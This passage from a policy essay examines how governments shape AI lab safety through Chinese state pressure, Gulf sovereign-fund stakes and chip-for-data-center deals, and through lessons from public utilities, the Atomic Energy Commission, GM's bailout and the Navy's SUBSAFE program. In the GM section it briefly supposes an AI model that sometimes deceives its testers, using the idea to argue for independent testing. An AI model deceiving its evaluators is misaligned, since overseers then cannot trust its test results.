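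The Chinese state also slows its AI companies down. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until August 31, after new rules took effect. The government made the country's best-known chatbot wait more than five months even though China was well behind the United States at the time. Its pressure on DeepSeek to use Huawei chips also delayed the company. Both cases show that the government will accept some delay.

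American labs could also delay releases somewhat and keep their lead. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If every American lab spent a month testing each model before release while it continued training the next one, the lead in released models would shrink from seven months to six and then stay there. The labs' private lead in research would hardly change. The delay could slow Chinese developers that train their models on American models' answers, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing.

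If labs paused training before every model, the lost months would add up. A two-year pause by American labs alone would probably give China the lead. Competition with China is therefore a good objection to a long pause by one country. It is a poor objection to a few weeks of tests, and it doesn't apply to measures that take no time, such as publishing a safety framework.

### The same argument in Beijing

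Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has argued that failing to develop AI is the greatest insecurity. Local officials treat success in AI as a matter of prestige. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presented Zhipu's stock-market listing as putting the company at the front of a global race.

China can point to real American pressure. The United States has restricted chip sales and, in January 2025, put Zhipu on an export blacklist over alleged military ties. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Chinese leaders could also conclude from Hegseth's strategy that the Pentagon would not wait for them.

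This evidence explains why China wants its own chips, but it does not show that Chinese developers lack the resources for safety work. DeepSeek raised about 156.5 billion yuan in 2026, and 1 percent of that would provide about 1.6 billion yuan for testing. Many tests for dangerous abilities need far less computing power than training does. A chip shortage may even give a lab a reason to test early, since it would lack the chips to retrain a model that turns out to be unsafe.

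Each government uses the other's haste to justify its own. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, hostility between teams leads both to take fewer precautions. Both governments also wrongly assume that all safety work causes delay. Either country could publish the results of testing its AI models for biological weapons risks, or require companies to report serious accidents, without delaying training.

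### Did state ownership make developers less careful?

State shareholding cannot explain most of DeepSeek's poor safety record, because all three poor assessments came out in 2025, when no state investor owned any of the company. Zhipu already had several state shareholders that year and got the same grade from the Future of Life Institute. Comparing only two companies on a rough grading scale cannot rule out a small effect from state ownership. DeepSeek's decision to release weights and the lack of a legal duty to test for catastrophic risks are more likely causes.

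State control had a much clearer effect on political content. Companies built question banks and filters because they could not launch without them, which suggests that they would also test for dangerous abilities if registration depended on it. DeepSeek reportedly plans to apply for a Shanghai listing by the end of 2026 (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). Its prospectus should show whether the national AI fund has a veto or any other special right in addition to its votes.

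## Gulf state funds as shareholders in American AI labs

The governments of Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia own parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through investment funds and companies. The known stakes are small and carry little voting power. But these governments can also provide money, land and electricity for the data centers that AI labs need, and they want American chips in return.

### Who owns what

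MGX, an AI investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched in 2024, has invested in all three labs. Its founding partners are the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and G42, an AI company that builds data centers. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chairs both MGX and G42. MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in 2026, its fifth follow-on investment in the company.

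The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which manages more than $580 billion, invested in three consecutive Anthropic funding rounds, Zawya reported. It has also invested in xAI. The largest known Saudi investment came from Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX absorbed the lab in February 2026. At the valuations of the time, the investment bought about 1.3 percent of xAI, which became roughly 0.25 percent of the merged company.

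| Lab and date of round | Raised | Valuation | Known Gulf state investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| xAI, early 2026 | $20 billion | about $230 billion | MGX, QIA, Humain |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, QIA |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | MGX |
| Anthropic, later in 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, QIA |

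Other foreign states own shares too. Singapore's state investor, GIC (2026), led Anthropic's February round with the investment firm Coatue.

MGX bought more Anthropic shares when the company went public in November 2026, and its stake had a paper gain of about $20 billion by the end of the first day's trading. That would make it one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic partners, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). The stake's total value also includes what MGX paid for the shares. Assuming it paid $10 billion, the stake was worth $30 billion, or 3 percent of a company worth $1 trillion.

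### Amodei's message about Gulf money

Anthropic used to be more selective about its investors. It had turned down Saudi money, according to a CNBC report cited by American Bazaar. It still gained a Gulf shareholder in 2024, when an arm of Mubadala bought about $500 million of its non-voting shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, but that money went to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic.

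On July 20, 2025, Dario Amodei told his staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The message leaked within days. In it, he estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without that money (Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*).

Amodei admitted that the deals would "enrich dictators," according to The Decoder, although he had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. He also worried about influence, because an investor who might join the next round has some power over a company even without asking for anything, and he expected that the largest sums might come with requests. He particularly opposed large training data centers in the region, because authoritarian governments could use control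 over them to gain military power or pressure democracies.

He therefore wanted the investment to be narrow and purely financial. Anthropic would see how many billions it could raise on those terms and refuse any further demands from investors.

Amodei thought it was consistent to support a rule against Gulf funding for every lab and still take the money if no such rule existed. This is partly reasonable, since one lab's refusal would not have kept Gulf money out of AI. But the same argument could justify the next concession. If OpenAI and xAI train models in the Gulf and get cheaper computing power, Anthropic could say it has to follow. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* read Amodei's message as a sign that even labs with ethical reputations give up their principles to pay for data centers.

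### Data centers in exchange for chips

Gulf governments want a profitable industry that can outlast oil. They have cheap energy and plenty of capital, but no company in the region makes advanced AI chips, and they need American approval to import them. A share in a lab can bring them a partner that will use their data centers and supply AI services to their citizens.

G42 is building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. MGX was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project in the United States. It has also bought the American company Aligned Data Centers with partners, and is planning up to three gigawatts of capacity in France with Mistral and the state bank Bpifrance.

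The United States has required licenses for sales of advanced chips to the Gulf since 2023. Officials feared that China would get the technology through companies such as G42, which used Chinese equipment. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, after G42 had promised to remove that equipment.

In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced a five-gigawatt data-center campus there. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In return, the UAE promised to pay for data centers in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home.

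The Commerce Department issued its first licenses under the agreement that fall, for projects by American companies. On November 19, 2025, it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A GB300 does more than twice as many calculations per second as an H200. Running at 40 percent of peak speed for 90 days, 35,000 of them could do about 2.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, more than twice the threshold in California's law on frontier AI. That would give either company enough computing power to train a very large model, though it would still need researchers to do the work.

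The same day, xAI and Humain announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. Humain bought its xAI shares three months later. Chips, data centers and shares were clearly parts of one relationship, but no public document makes buying shares in a lab a condition for getting chips.

Another financial tie makes the approvals harder to interpret. In spring 2025 MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Officials also had ordinary reasons to approve the chip exports, since American companies would run most of the planned computing capacity and the Gulf states might otherwise have bought from Huawei.

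### How a small shareholder could affect safety

Voting is the weakest way for a state fund to influence a lab. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class A shares, which are sold to the public, have one vote each, while Class N shares, which mainly belong to business partners, have none. MGX bought in the public offering, so it probably has some votes. But a single share held by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, and all the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9 percent.

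*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. With Amazon and Google holding 28 percent of the company in non-voting shares, MGX would have about 2 percent of the general vote if it owned 3 percent of the company, all in Class A shares. It could not win a vote against the founders even if every other shareholder supported it.

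The other labs are no easier to outvote. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX.

Withholding future investment is a more serious threat, and the one that worried Amodei. Anthropic has accepted conditional funding from other companies. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Anthropic blacked out those targets in the published contracts. If Anthropic held back a model for three months of tests, it could miss a target and lose the money. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that anyone has used them to pressure the company. There is no public evidence that a Gulf fund has similar rights, so it is conjecture that one would use future funding to influence safety decisions.

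Anthropic also needs Gulf money less than it did in 2025. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it had $131 billion on hand before going public and expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November. Together, these are 3.5 times the $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the year after September 30. But its longer-term commitments total about $900 billion, so it may need large investors again if its revenue stops growing. OpenAI, which still loses money and has yet to go public, has more reason to keep MGX satisfied.

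A Gulf state could gain more influence over an AI lab by hosting its data centers than by owning its shares. Suppose the UAE's police want to use ChatGPT to find critics of the government in millions of private messages. OpenAI could refuse, but it would know that the same government controls the land and electricity for one of OpenAI's largest planned data centers. The data-center deals are public, but no one has shown that a Gulf government has used one to win a concession on surveillance or safety.

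Hosting a model abroad also makes it harder to keep the technology from rivals. A data center needs a copy of the model's weights even if it is used only to answer users' questions, so a dishonest employee could try to steal them. Guards and encryption reduce this risk, and the United States can make them conditions of a chip license. The Gulf states would also risk losing the American licenses they need to add or replace chips if they seized a lab's servers.

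The best-documented effect of Gulf investment is faster growth, since that is what the labs wanted the money for. The investment could help or harm safety. MGX said that Anthropic's $65 billion round would pay for computing capacity and for "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" (interpretability is the study of how models produce their answers). But more computing capacity also lets a lab train powerful models sooner.

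By investing in three competitors, MGX may also help keep all of them in the race. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, if teams know nothing about anyone's capability and both enmity and *μ* equal 1, going from two teams to three raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. MGX's investment has this effect only if a lab would have dropped out without Gulf money, which seems unlikely for OpenAI or Anthropic given how many other investors wanted their shares. On the other hand, MGX is like a government with shares in every lab in that it has little reason to care which lab wins, although it would also profit from renting data centers to labs that are rushing.

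### Do the limits on foreign investors work?

The usual reply to these worries is that non-voting shares leave a lab's founders and directors in charge, and that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments that could threaten national security. CFIUS, which the Treasury Department chairs, can attach conditions to a deal or ask the president to block it.

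CFIUS can review even a small stake in a company with sensitive technology or personal data if the investor gets a board seat, access to secret technical information, or a role in important decisions. A fund that wants to avoid a long review has a reason not to ask for any of these. The rules therefore work partly by keeping investors passive, which is close to the limit Amodei wanted.

This addresses the concern about votes and secret information well. It does much less about future funding, because a passive investor can still decline to buy more shares, and no regulator can force it to invest. CFIUS also has no authority over a data center that an American lab rents in Abu Dhabi. The US government has to control such data centers through chip licenses, and the officials who issue those licenses also want Gulf money for American data centers.

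CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders may not know whether it examined MGX's or QIA's purchases or imposed conditions on them. The administration has promised faster reviews for investors from friendly countries, and the Gulf states are eager to invest more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, reports that Anthropic went public while a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies.

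### Has Gulf money changed the labs?

Anthropic changed its policy on whose money to accept because of the prospect of Gulf investment. Amodei gave the need for capital as his reason, which is stronger evidence of the cause than timing alone. There is no comparable evidence that a Gulf shareholder changed a safety test, usage policy or release date at any of the three labs.

Events in February 2026 provide some evidence in both directions. MGX and QIA invested in Anthropic the same month it dropped its promise to pause training, but only the timing connects the two. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms that month, although the sanctions threatened billions of dollars in revenue and therefore the value of its investors' shares. Any objections from the new shareholders did not prevent the refusal.

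Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Shareholder pressure could explain this, but a company writes such a filing for every possible investor, so it is weak evidence about the Gulf funds in particular. Google dropped its ban on weapons work even though it pays for its AI mostly out of its own profits.

Amodei has continued to criticize chip sales to China since QIA invested, but Qatar has no obvious reason to object to that. A better test would be whether he publicly opposes a large chip sale to Qatar or the UAE, or turns down a Gulf data center after his competitors have accepted one.

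## What older industries show about states as owners and regulators

Most government deals with AI companies are less than two years old, so there is little evidence yet of their effect on safety. Governments have a much longer record in other industries, where they have run hospitals and waterworks under their own pollution laws, promoted nuclear power while licensing reactors, owned a carmaker while investigating its defects, and bought submarines from private shipyards.

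### Do public facilities break more rules?

The best measurements come from environmental law, because the same rules apply to public and private facilities. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the US Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities.

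The study covers these industries because their public and private facilities, such as hospitals, do much the same work. Its regressions control for the state, the year, the facility's past violations, and the surrounding county's income, racial makeup and unemployment rate. They also control for features such as a plant's size or a utility's water source.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
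|---|---|---|
| Any air-pollution violation in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air-pollution violation in a year | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

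The differences are small in absolute terms. About 5 percent of the power plants and hospitals were in serious violation in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point.

The evidence that regulators go easier on public facilities is weaker, since only one of the three results is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro reply that their data cover nearly every facility, so they need not worry about an unrepresentative sample. That is only partly convincing, because even a complete record is partly shaped by chance, such as which plant an inspector visited. The difference in air violations also stopped being significant when they added every other type of large polluter.

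They attribute the pattern to politics. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade elected officials to raise rates. A public manager also risks less by breaking the rules, because the utility will not lose investors or go out of business. Regulators know that a fine on a town's waterworks falls on the residents they are trying to protect, and that the town may have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

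Later research supports the finding on health violations but complicates the rest. Fu, Liu and Swallow, in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, analyzed more than two million drinking-water violations from 1988 to 2017. Public systems had more health violations, but about two-thirds of the difference disappeared when the comparison was limited to systems in the same municipality and year. Much of the apparent effect of ownership therefore came from local conditions.

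Public systems in this larger dataset had fewer failures to test and report, the opposite of the earlier result. System size explains part of the conflict. Konisky and Teodoro left out systems serving fewer than 10,000 people, while Fu and colleagues included even motels and restaurants with their own supply. Among large systems in the same state, Fu and colleagues also find more reporting failures under public ownership. They suspect that some private owners skip tests on purpose because a missed test costs less than discovering contamination. An AI lab has a similar incentive, since it will have no alarming results to report if it never tests whether its model can help with biological weapons.

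Following the same systems through a change of ownership gives better evidence of cause than comparing different towns. *Privatization and Quality* (Sorensen Montoya, 2024) followed 49 municipal water systems across four states after private companies bought them between 2001 and 2022, and compared them with similar systems that stayed public. After a sale, violations fell by about 1.4 a year and the average level of regulated contaminants fell by 20 percent. Private systems also tend to charge more. The buyers were often large companies with access to more specialists than a small town has, so expertise may explain the improvement as much as ownership does.

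These results apply only partly to AI. Intel can raise its prices without a city council's approval, and it has private shareholders and competitors, so a passive 10 percent government stake gives it few of a public utility's reasons to break rules. The regulators' reluctance is more likely to apply to AI because it does not depend on profit. The regulators in these studies earned no dividends from the facilities they inspected. Officials who rely on a lab's model for military planning could be just as reluctant to shut it down, even if the government owns no shares in the lab.

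### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's nuclear program, including its weapons. In 1954, Congress told the AEC both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over safety regulation. The AEC had a conflict of interest even though it owned no shares in the electric companies that built reactors, because strict safety rules raised the cost of the reactors it was supposed to promote.

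In 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to separate regulation from development by having its regulatory staff report directly to the commissioners instead of to the manager who ran its development programs. But the same five commissioners still led both. By the end of the 1960s, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, critics were attacking the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant location and the environment.

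The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) damaged its reputation most by how it handled bad news. A study it published in 1957 estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s, for the larger reactors that companies were then ordering, put the figure as high as 45,000. The AEC did not release the update until 1973. Both figures assumed an extremely unlikely accident, but an agency without a duty to promote reactors would have had less reason to hide the second one.

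A dispute over emergency cooling showed the same problem. If a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system must flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho around the start of 1971, most of the emergency water never reached the model core. The AEC issued interim rules that it considered adequate, but at public hearings that began in 1972, experts from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were adequate. The AEC tightened the rules at the end of 1973.

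In the 1971 *Calvert Cliffs* case, a federal appeals court also ruled against the Atomic Energy Commission, ordering it to properly consider the environmental effects of reactors. *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell 1992) explains that the decision extended the requirement for an environmental impact statement to nuclear reactors.

President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate research agency opened on January 19, 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy. NRC (2014) credits the split with making oversight of the industry credible, though the agency is not a neutral judge of its own founding.

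After the AEC's split, the NRC's leaders had no reactor program to defend. In March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in calculating how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. It is hard to prove the AEC would have acted differently, since in its last months it ordered 21 reactors to shut down and check for cracked pipes.

Two weeks after the NRC's order, a stuck valve and confused operators caused the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but the NRC had not made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's staff, had also kept some of the AEC's promotional attitude. Rothwell adds that rapid changes in the industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed the NRC's employees.

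The split also left out the government's own nuclear weapons plants. The Energy Department continued to run them and largely regulated itself. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over suspected environmental crimes, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty. The comparison with commercial reactors is imperfect because the weapons plants had older equipment and more secrecy, but their record suggests what could happen when a government never separates running plants from regulating them.

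Some supporters of nuclear power think the split went too far. A regulator gets the blame for an accident but no credit for a reactor that replaces a coal plant, so it may demand too much caution. Congress partly accepted this argument in 2024, when it told the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. But orders for new reactors were already collapsing in the mid-1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose, so the NRC cannot have caused the whole decline.

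The US Commerce Department now promotes American AI, tests it and can restrict its export, much as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The AEC's history suggests that a separate agency would help more than a firewall inside the department. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited the AEC's legal power to license reactors, whereas Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has no such power over AI models, so independence alone would not let it stop a release. AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. The AEC took about two years to settle its rules on emergency cooling, and a rule about a particular AI model that took that long would be out of date when it was finished.

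### General Motors under government ownership

The US Treasury received about 61 percent of General Motors (GM) in July 2009 in return for rescuing it from collapse, and sold its last shares in December 2013. During those years, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, was still responsible for investigating defects in GM's cars.

The administration planned to sell the Treasury's shares in companies as soon as practical, stay out of daily management, and vote only on central matters such as the choice of directors. Brown and Clowers (2009) described this plan in *Troubled Asset Relief Program*, their testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They warned that managing the shares directly could create a conflict of interest if the government also regulated the company. A trust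 run by outsiders would reduce this risk but make the government less accountable for the investment.

As with Intel, US officials used their power over General Motors most forcefully before the government owned its shares. They rejected GM's first restructuring plan and forced out its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March 2009. Once the government was a shareholder, officials had to balance getting the most money for taxpayers against selling the stake quickly, goals that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) considered potentially in conflict. The Treasury sold almost half its GM shares for $13.5 billion in November 2010.

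The first safety controversy concerned the Chevrolet Volt, a plug-in hybrid. On June 6, 2011, a Volt caught fire three weeks after NHTSA had crash-tested it, but the public did not hear of it until November. Republicans on a House committee asked whether the government's 32 percent stake in General Motors had delayed the news (Financial Advisor, *Volt delay shows unnatural Obama GM ties Republicans say*). In a report, their staff also accused regulators of being unprepared for the risks of car batteries (Frommer, 2012, *House Panel Challenges Government Response on Volt*).

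The two accusations suggest different causes. An agency with little experience of battery fires might need months to work out what had happened, regardless of who owned GM. NHTSA knew of no battery fire after a crash on the road, and it closed its investigation in January 2012 without finding a defect. Officials also had a reason to protect the Volt that was unrelated to the government's shares in GM, because the government was giving each buyer a $7,500 tax credit, as the committee's chairman told a U.S. House hearing.

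The ignition-switch failure was far more serious. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, turning off the engine and disabling the air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. *What the government knew or not* (2014), a commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer, asked whether the delay in recalling the cars was a case of "conflict of interest and willful blindness."

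The timing of the recall looks less suspicious given that NHTSA had already missed the defect before the government owned GM. The agency decided against an investigation in 2007, under private ownership, and again in 2010, under state ownership, according to Just Auto's *US GM recall complaint data handled improperly by NHTSA report*. The recall may also have come when it did because an engineer working for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt discovered in 2013 that GM had quietly changed the switch years earlier. The company's own inquiry followed.

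*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, attributes NHTSA's mistakes to poor data, weak training and careless procedures. It links the General Motors ignition switch to more than 110 deaths. NHTSA received about 330 complaints a day and set aside about 90 percent of them after a quick look. In 2007 two employees read a police report that identified the switch as a possible reason an air bag had failed, but neither noted the connection. The screener assigned to monitor the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over the task.

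NHTSA was also lax with companies that the government did not own. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General describes a recreational vehicle maker that failed to report deaths and injuries for almost ten years after NHTSA discovered the problem. Brookings' *Capture by Main Street* suggests that carmakers had too much influence over the agency, which would explain its weak response to GM even if the Treasury's shares played no role.

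In 2010 Toyota, GM's rival, paid almost $49 million in federal penalties for recalling cars too slowly, and some of its defenders suspected that Washington was helping GM. But Toyota's defects were already getting intense public attention, while NHTSA had not yet understood GM's. In February 2011, when the Treasury owned about a third of GM, the Transportation Department announced that NASA engineers had found no electronic fault behind Toyota's sudden-acceleration cases. The department would have had little reason to publicize that result if it were trying to protect GM.

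State ownership did not help find the defect either. Two former members of the government's auto task force said they had not known about the switch, according to Fox Business' *Auto task force members say were not aware*. One said the task force never met with GM's lower-level engineers. A government shareholder in an AI lab could easily have the same problem, because the engineer who knows that a model sometimes deceives its testers may be several levels below anyone who meets with investors.

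The rescue probably affected safety incentives more through the bankruptcy than through NHTSA. The task force had "significant leverage" over how GM divided its assets and debts, according to an inspector general's report quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *U.S. government said unaware of GM faulty switches in bailout* (2014). The court-approved plan left earlier defect claims and lawsuits with the old company's estate rather than the new GM, according to Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014). An appeals court ruled in 2016 that GM could not use this protection to block many of the ignition-switch claims, because it had never warned the owners. If Washington rescued an AI lab, similar protection could remove one of the main financial reasons to prevent accidents.

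GM's case may understate the risk of favoritism in AI. Its regulator had clear legal powers and belonged to a different department from the one that held the shares, whereas the Commerce Department both manages the Intel stake and issues export licenses. The government could also have more money at risk in AI, even with a smaller stake. GM's recalls in 2014 cost it about $4.1 billion, so a 32 percent owner's share would have been $1.3 billion. An owner of 5 percent of OpenAI would lose more than three times as much from a rule that cut the company's value by a tenth.

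### The Navy as a strict customer

The US Navy shows that a government customer can raise safety standards. On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a seawater pipe had probably burst in the engine room. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, workers had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound, and 14 percent were substandard. The submarine went back to sea even though, at that rate, about 420 of its joints were substandard.

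The Navy responded within months by creating SUBSAFE, a certification program for every part that keeps water out of a submarine or helps it surface after flooding. The shipyard must produce records showing that each part is made of the right material and passed its tests. If the record for a weld is missing, the Navy does not accept the welder's word that the weld is sound. The manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a requirement unless independent engineers agree. A separate safety office audits the work.

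Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Better designs and training must explain some of the improvement. Government ownership alone does not explain it, because the Soviet navy, also a state customer, lost three nuclear submarines at sea between 1970 and 1989.

The Navy's reactor program has an even better record, with thousands of reactor-years of operation and, by the Navy's account, no reactor accident. Its record suggests that separating promotion from regulation is not always necessary. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the program for more than three decades, held positions in both the Navy and the AEC. His office developed the reactors, set their safety rules, chose the officers who ran them and placed its own representatives in the shipyards.

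Several conditions made this arrangement work. The Navy would suffer directly from an accident, which could kill its sailors and lead foreign ports to turn its ships away. It was the only buyer of American nuclear submarines, so a shipyard that disliked its standards could not sell the submarines to anyone else. Rickover's engineers knew enough to challenge the contractors, and he stayed long enough to face the consequences of his decisions. His successors serve eight-year terms, which protects them from pressure by an impatient admiral or president.

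Strict rules still depend on honest evidence. A metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines from 1985 to 2017. The Navy did not catch her, but a colleague at the foundry eventually noticed the suspicious results. A government that relies on an AI lab's own test reports could be deceived in the same way, so it would be wise to repeat some of the tests itself.

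The Pentagon meets few of these conditions when it buys AI. Its 2025 contract with OpenAI provides only a small share of the company's revenue, so the military cannot set standards for the whole business as the Navy did for shipyards. Hegseth's strategy also gives officials a way to waive tests that delay deployment, which SUBSAFE was designed to prevent managers from doing. AI is also harder to certify than a submarine. An inspector can measure the thickness of a pipe, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model will behave well in situations its developers did not anticipate.

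The Navy's strongest incentive for safety was that its own people were inside the submarine. The Pentagon has a similar reason to demand AI that does not give commanders bad advice or leak secrets. It has much less reason to worry about a public chatbot that helps a stranger make a virus, because most of the victims would be civilians. An independent Pentagon office with its own engineers and the authority to reject unsafe models could make military AI more reliable, but it would have little control over the versions that everyone else uses.
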